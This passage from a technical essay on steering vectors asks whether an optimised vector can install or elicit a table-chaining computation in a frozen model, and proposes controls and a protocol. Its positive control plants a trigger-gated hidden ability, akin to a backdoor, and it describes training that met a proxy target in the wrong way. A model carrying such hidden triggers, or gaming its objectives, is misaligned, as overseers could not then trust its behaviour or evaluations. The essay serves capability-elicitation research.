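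For the two tables, the smallest training set is a single question. A vector can easily hold one answer, so a loss that stays high points to a bug, a poor step size, a tight length limit or a bad position. The experimenter can then fit ten questions, one complete pair of tables, and finally many pairs. If the training score drops only at the last stage, the optimiser can evidently find solutions at that layer, and either one vector isn't enough for all the pairs or the weights can't do the computation the pairs share.

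A perfect score on one complete pair means very little, because the vector may have memorised the combined table. An arbitrary table that maps each number from 0 to 99 to a number in the same range has 100 entries of log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits each, or about 664 bits in total. A vector of 1,600 numbers could store that using less than half a bit per number.

Training a second vector on the same questions with shuffled answers shows how much a vector memorises. No rule connects the shuffled answers to the tables, so any training accuracy above chance must come from memorising. The first vector probably doesn't use the tables in the weights if it fits the real answers no better than the second fits the shuffled ones.

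### A target that training met in the wrong way

Jayabahu and Adeleke studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which often keeps reasoning long after it could give the right answer. They found a direction at layer 18 of 28, the halt vector, that shortens the reasoning when added to the residual stream. To get the model to produce this change without any intervention, they then trained a LoRA on layers 0 to 18 and froze the later layers.

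The first target was a single number measuring how far the state points along the halt direction. Training raised that number, but in the version that raised it most, reasoning on the training problems became 43% longer and accuracy fell from 81% to 57%.

The second target was the whole state that steering would have produced, with every other direction kept at its natural value. Using this target shortened the reasoning by 25%, with accuracy at 79%. On five sets of unseen problems, the model reasoned 20% to 24% less, and accuracy changed by less than three points.

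The likely explanation is that constraining a single number leaves thousands of other dimensions free to change, and the frozen later layers use those dimensions too. For each unit of movement along the halt direction, the state moved at least 5.22 units in other directions with the first target, but at most 3.66 with the second. A loss for the two tables could fail in the same way if it rewarded a state only because a classifier detects 010 in it. Training might then satisfy the classifier without giving c an input it can use.

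This experiment trained weights, so it is not evidence that an optimised vector can install a computation in a frozen model. But it shows that the choice of target can determine the outcome. If Jayabahu and Adeleke had stopped after the first target, they might have concluded that the early layers couldn't learn to produce the halt signal.

They also tested whether movement in other directions had caused one of their own null results, by adding a penalty for that movement to the first target. They decided beforehand how small the unwanted movement had to become, relative to movement along the halt direction, before they would test the model on new problems. At the strongest setting, the penalty reduced the unwanted movement from 0.769 to 0.041, but movement along the halt direction also fell, from 0.147 to 0.0008, leaving almost no edit to test. They called the result uninformative because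 no run had reached the condition they wanted to study. A failure with a vector that a strong length penalty has shrunk to almost nothing is uninformative for the same reason.

### Layers, lengths and natural states

The halt vector also illustrates how much the choice of layer matters. Jayabahu and Adeleke added it at four layers in turn, each time with a length equal to 10% of the average state's:

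| Layer | Median reasoning length, in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 4,746 | 72% |
| 6 | 981 | 14% |
| 12 | 3,685 | 28% |
| 18 | 3,256 | 56% |
| 24 | 4,619 | 72% |

Trying only layer 24 would have shown almost no effect, and trying only layer 6 would have shown the model breaking down. Even at layer 18, raising the vector's length from 10% to 25% cut the median reasoning to 18 tokens and accuracy to 12%. The layer where the information is easiest to read also isn't necessarily the best one to change, since a classifier based on the halt direction worked best at layer 6 but layer 18 gave the best control over reasoning length.

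A steering vector must be long enough to change the output but not so long that it degrades it. The range of useful lengths may be narrow or empty, and *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that researchers usually choose the strength by ad hoc tuning. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) reports that a steering vector often has to be about as long as the state, or longer, to have the desired effect. A strict length limit can therefore exclude every vector that works.

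A long vector, on the other hand, can move the state to where later layers don't respond sensibly. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that natural states lie close to a low-dimensional surface, and that later layers process a state less reliably the further it is from that surface. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tests a similar idea with questions such as "What is four days after Monday?". Moving the state in a straight line produced less natural outputs than moving it along a surface fitted to the model's own states. States optimised to produce a natural sequence of outputs also followed the surface. Gradient descent can therefore find natural states when its target is natural behaviour, but a fixed vector can only move every state in a straight line in the same direction.

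An experimenter can compare the edited states with natural ones and check whether the vector also damages the model's predictions on unrelated text. Comparing states isn't enough on its own, because in the failed halt experiments the movement in other directions stayed within the model's normal variation, yet the model still produced rambling, repetitive text.

### Effects that a score hides

Accuracy can stay at zero even when the vector makes the right answer much more likely. If the vector raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to 15% but a wrong answer keeps 20%, a model that always gives its most likely answer will still be wrong every time. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) recommends measuring probabilities instead of sampled outputs and using proper baselines. According to the paper, better measurements mostly made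 steering look less effective than earlier reports had claimed.

Grading errors can also produce a false zero. One of Jayabahu and Adeleke's measures indicated that the model could not correctly answer any of a set of competition problems partway through its reasoning. The measure compared LaTeX strings, so it treated two ways of writing the same number as different answers. With a grader that recognises equivalent answers, the model was right 86% of the time when the researchers made it answer at the point where its confidence had settled.

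A good training curve can make a failed optimisation look like a success. Jayabahu and Adeleke also trained the model to prefer the shorter of two given solutions. It learned to rank all the pairs correctly, but its own solutions did not get shorter. The experimenter therefore has to check what the model does on the training questions as well as the loss.

### Behaviours that one direction doesn't fit

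Steering is also much more reliable for some behaviours than for others, even with the same model and method. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested 36 behaviours and personality traits in Llama 2 7B Chat with multiple-choice questions. He made a steering vector for each one by subtracting the average state for answers without the behaviour from the average for answers with it. Across all behaviours, the vectors moved the model the wrong way on about a third of the test questions, with a range from 3% for the most reliable behaviour to 50% for the least.

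Two measurements on the training examples predicted how well steering worked. It worked better when the individual state differences pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of states were well separated along the vector. Differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. For the easiest behaviours to steer, a typical individual difference was about twice as long as the average vector, and for the hardest, more than four times as long.

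Braun tried seven kinds of training prompt, including some with instructions and worked examples. They produced quite different vectors, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but no kind was clearly better than the others, and the same behaviours tended to be hard for all of them. He concludes that adding a constant is too simple a change for behaviours the model doesn't represent along one direction. His vectors were differences of averages, so gradient descent might do better on the hard behaviours.

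Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*. They looked for directions in which a tiny change to the steering vector changes the model's behaviour a lot. Steering along these directions had erratic effects that varied from input to input, and it reversed the intended behaviour in 53% to 100% of cases, depending on the condition.

An average near zero can mean that the vector does nothing, or that it helps on half the questions and harms the other half. For the two tables, the experimenter should look at the change in probability for each question. Before any search, the experimenter could also use Braun's measure of agreement to check whether one constant shift would fit every value that g passes to c.

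### Extra tokens that brought no improvement

Failures are harder to interpret when a project changes several things at once. One experimenter tried to teach four base models to use filler tokens, which carry no information but give the model more positions to compute in. The experimenter repeated every token of ordinary text, so that "The quick brown" became "The The quick quick brown brown", and trained a LoRA on each model. The score was the number of bits each model needed per character of the real text, not counting the filler.

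As a control, the project trained LoRAs on the same text without filler. Performance held steady, so the choice of text wasn't the problem. With filler, the models hardly ever did better than the originals, apart from a marginal gain in a DeepSeek model.

The experimenter named three possible causes of the failure but tested none of them. The LoRA may have been too limited, and training all the weights would test this. Training may have been too short, although progress seemed to have levelled off. A commenter pointed out that progress always appears to level off when the learning rate shrinks towards the end of a run, so a longer run with a constant rate would be a better test. Or there may be nothing to gain without more serial computation. *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* argues that filler helps only with work a model can do in parallel. Testing one parallel task and one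 chain of lookups would separate this cause from the other two.

Later results suggest further causes. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found that filler helped open models on tasks such as recalling two facts and adding them, but only when it came between the question and the answer, a position that ordinary text doesn't have. *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics* (2026) finds that where pause tokens are placed, and whether the model is trained to predict them, also change how gradients reach the surrounding text. It proposes putting them between sentences or reasoning steps, without training the model to predict them. The failed project also excluded the filler from the loss, but it put filler after every token.

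The metric may also have hidden a real effect. If filler saved one bit on 1% of the tokens, the average saving would be 0.01 bits per token, or about 0.0025 bits per character at four characters per token. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* reports that filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on competition mathematics from 45% to 51% when the model had to answer immediately. *Think Fast* (2026) combined many benchmarks and found practically no effect from up to 1,000 filler tokens, apart from small effects on a few individual benchmarks. These results are compatible if filler helps only on certain tasks. The failed project is therefore good evidence against a large general benefit from this recipe, but weak evidence about what the models could learn.

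### A gain that better prompting matched

Google DeepMind's attempt to steer Gemini 1.5 is closer to the experiments needed to answer this question, because the researchers trained single vectors by gradient descent and kept the model frozen. They used 256 questions from TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions. The training raised the probability of the right answer when they added the vector and lowered it when they subtracted the vector.

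On the first version of the model, the vector raised accuracy by 16 points. Putting the same 256 questions and answers in the prompt raised it by only four, from 74.6% to 78.8%, and a LoRA raised it by 17.8. On the second version, the vector worked just as well, raising accuracy from 75% to 92.6%, but worked examples in the prompt gave 95%, and a LoRA did at least as well. The researchers ended the project.

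The optimisation worked in both versions. The new model was better at learning from examples, which removed the vector's advantage over prompting. The researchers later thought the first version had been unusually poor at this. The result therefore counts as elicitation, although the prompt comparison on the first version could easily have suggested otherwise.

Another apparent success came from an error in the data. The vector seemed to carry over to a different test of made-up answers, in one case raising accuracy from 25% to 56%, but the researchers later found that they had reversed the correct answers. Their validation set also had only 256 questions, so they needed a gain of about ten points to be confident it was real.

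Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, found the same ranking in a broader comparison of ways to make two Gemma 2 models include given concepts in their responses. Prompting worked best, fine-tuning came second, and every steering method they tested did worse, including a vector trained by gradient descent. They chose each method's strength on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half, which avoided a common source of inflated scores.

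### An illustrative protocol for two tables

The following protocol combines these checks. It is only an illustration, and the sizes are convenient choices rather than an accepted standard.

1. The experimenter teaches a model 20 one-to-one tables on the numbers 0 to 99, using single lookups only, and freezes it once it gets at least 99% of them right.
2. To guard against elicitation, the experimenter tests the unmodified model on two lookups in a single pass, with several phrasings and up to 20 worked examples in the prompt.
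3. As a positive control, the experimenter chooses a random vector u and trains a copy of the model to chain tables only when u is present at layer 10. The experimenter then freezes the copy and runs a fresh search that has no access to u.
4. In the original model, the experimenter fits one vector at each of five layers with ten seeds, which makes 50 runs. Each run tries several length limits.
5. For comparison, the experimenter trains a LoRA on the same questions and a vector on shuffled answers, and tests 100 random vectors per layer with the same length as the trained ones.

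The vector's training questions come from only 15 of the 20 tables. These form 225 ordered pairs, counting a table followed by itself. The experimenter withholds 25 pairs completely and 20 of the 100 inputs for each of the other 200, which leaves 16,000 training questions. Storing their answers would take more than 90,000 bits, but a vector of 1,600 numbers holds only 51,200, so even high accuracy on the training questions would depend partly on the weights.

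The experimenter uses half of the withheld inputs to choose the length limit and the other half for scoring. Because the tables are one-to-one, a vector that stored the other 80 entries of a pair would let the model guess right 5% of the time instead of 1%. The withheld pairs are a stricter test, and the strictest uses the five tables not used to fit the vector. These tables form 25 pairs with 2,500 questions, and guessing would get about 25 right. Even 50 correct answers would be well above chance, though questions about the same pair aren't fully independent.

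An experimenter who plants a vector knows that a solution exists at that layer. The failed searches in *The Elicitation Game* and by Mack and Turner had no such guarantee, so they don't show whether there was a vector to find.

The experimenter must first confirm that the copy chains the withheld tables when u is present. This step could fail, since Balesni and colleagues' models did not learn to chain newly learned facts even when training could change their weights. If it does, the experimenter could still test the search with a simpler planted ability, such as swapping the two digits of a table's answer. Even if the search recovers a planted ability, it could miss a natural solution, which might work only for a much smaller range of vectors.

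### Fifty failures

Suppose the search recovers the planted ability but all 50 runs on the original model fail. If each run independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of 50 failures is (1 − p)⁵⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

At 95% confidence, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6%. Lowering this limit below 1% would take 299 attempts that all fail.

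The 6% applies to the five layers combined. Each layer had only ten runs, and ten failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. If a working vector exists at just one of the five layers, the experiment could easily have missed it. Different seeds also don't protect against a mistake shared by every run. If the labels were reversed, for example, all fifty would fail.

Even if 49 of 50 runs fail, one vector that passes every test on withheld tables shows that the frozen weights can do the computation. The experimenter should confirm the result on fresh questions, because the best of 50 runs will look somewhat better than it is.

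### What each result permits

The strongest conclusion depends on the controls as much as on the vector's own score:

| Result | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|
| The search misses the planted ability | The search is unreliable, so its failure says nothing about the original model |
| The search finds the planted ability, but the vector and the LoRA both fail on the training questions | This training doesn't teach the task, even when it can change weights |
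| The LoRA succeeds on withheld tables, but no vector does | The data are sufficient, and this search rarely or never finds a vector at these layers and lengths |
| Several fixed vectors succeed on withheld tables, but one doesn't | The frozen weights can do the computation, and one vector is probably too few |
| The vector succeeds only on training questions | It memorised answers |
| The vector succeeds on unseen inputs, but not on withheld pairs | It makes the model chain particular tables, without a general ability to chain |
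| Random vectors do equally well | The gain doesn't depend on the trained direction |
| The vector succeeds on withheld tables, and so do worked examples | The vector elicits an existing ability |
| The vector succeeds on withheld tables, while good prompts, worked examples and many samples fail | The vector installed a computation, as far as these tests can show |

None of the failures shows that the weights lack the computation. A successful LoRA doesn't show that either, because it may have added the missing part or only connected existing parts.

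Testing the second lookup separately gives more direct evidence. When the model answers a question about c alone, it holds some internal state for 010. The experimenter can use activation patching to copy that state into a two-table question, trying each layer from the point where g's result appears. If the model then gives c's entry for 010, the frozen layers can do the second lookup and only the connection between the two lookups is missing, so a search for a vector is still worthwhile. If the patch fails at every layer and position, the later layers probably can't use c in that form. This would be another null result, like Shih and colleagues' failed copies at a single early layer, so the experimenter should first check that the same patch changes the answer to a question about c alone.
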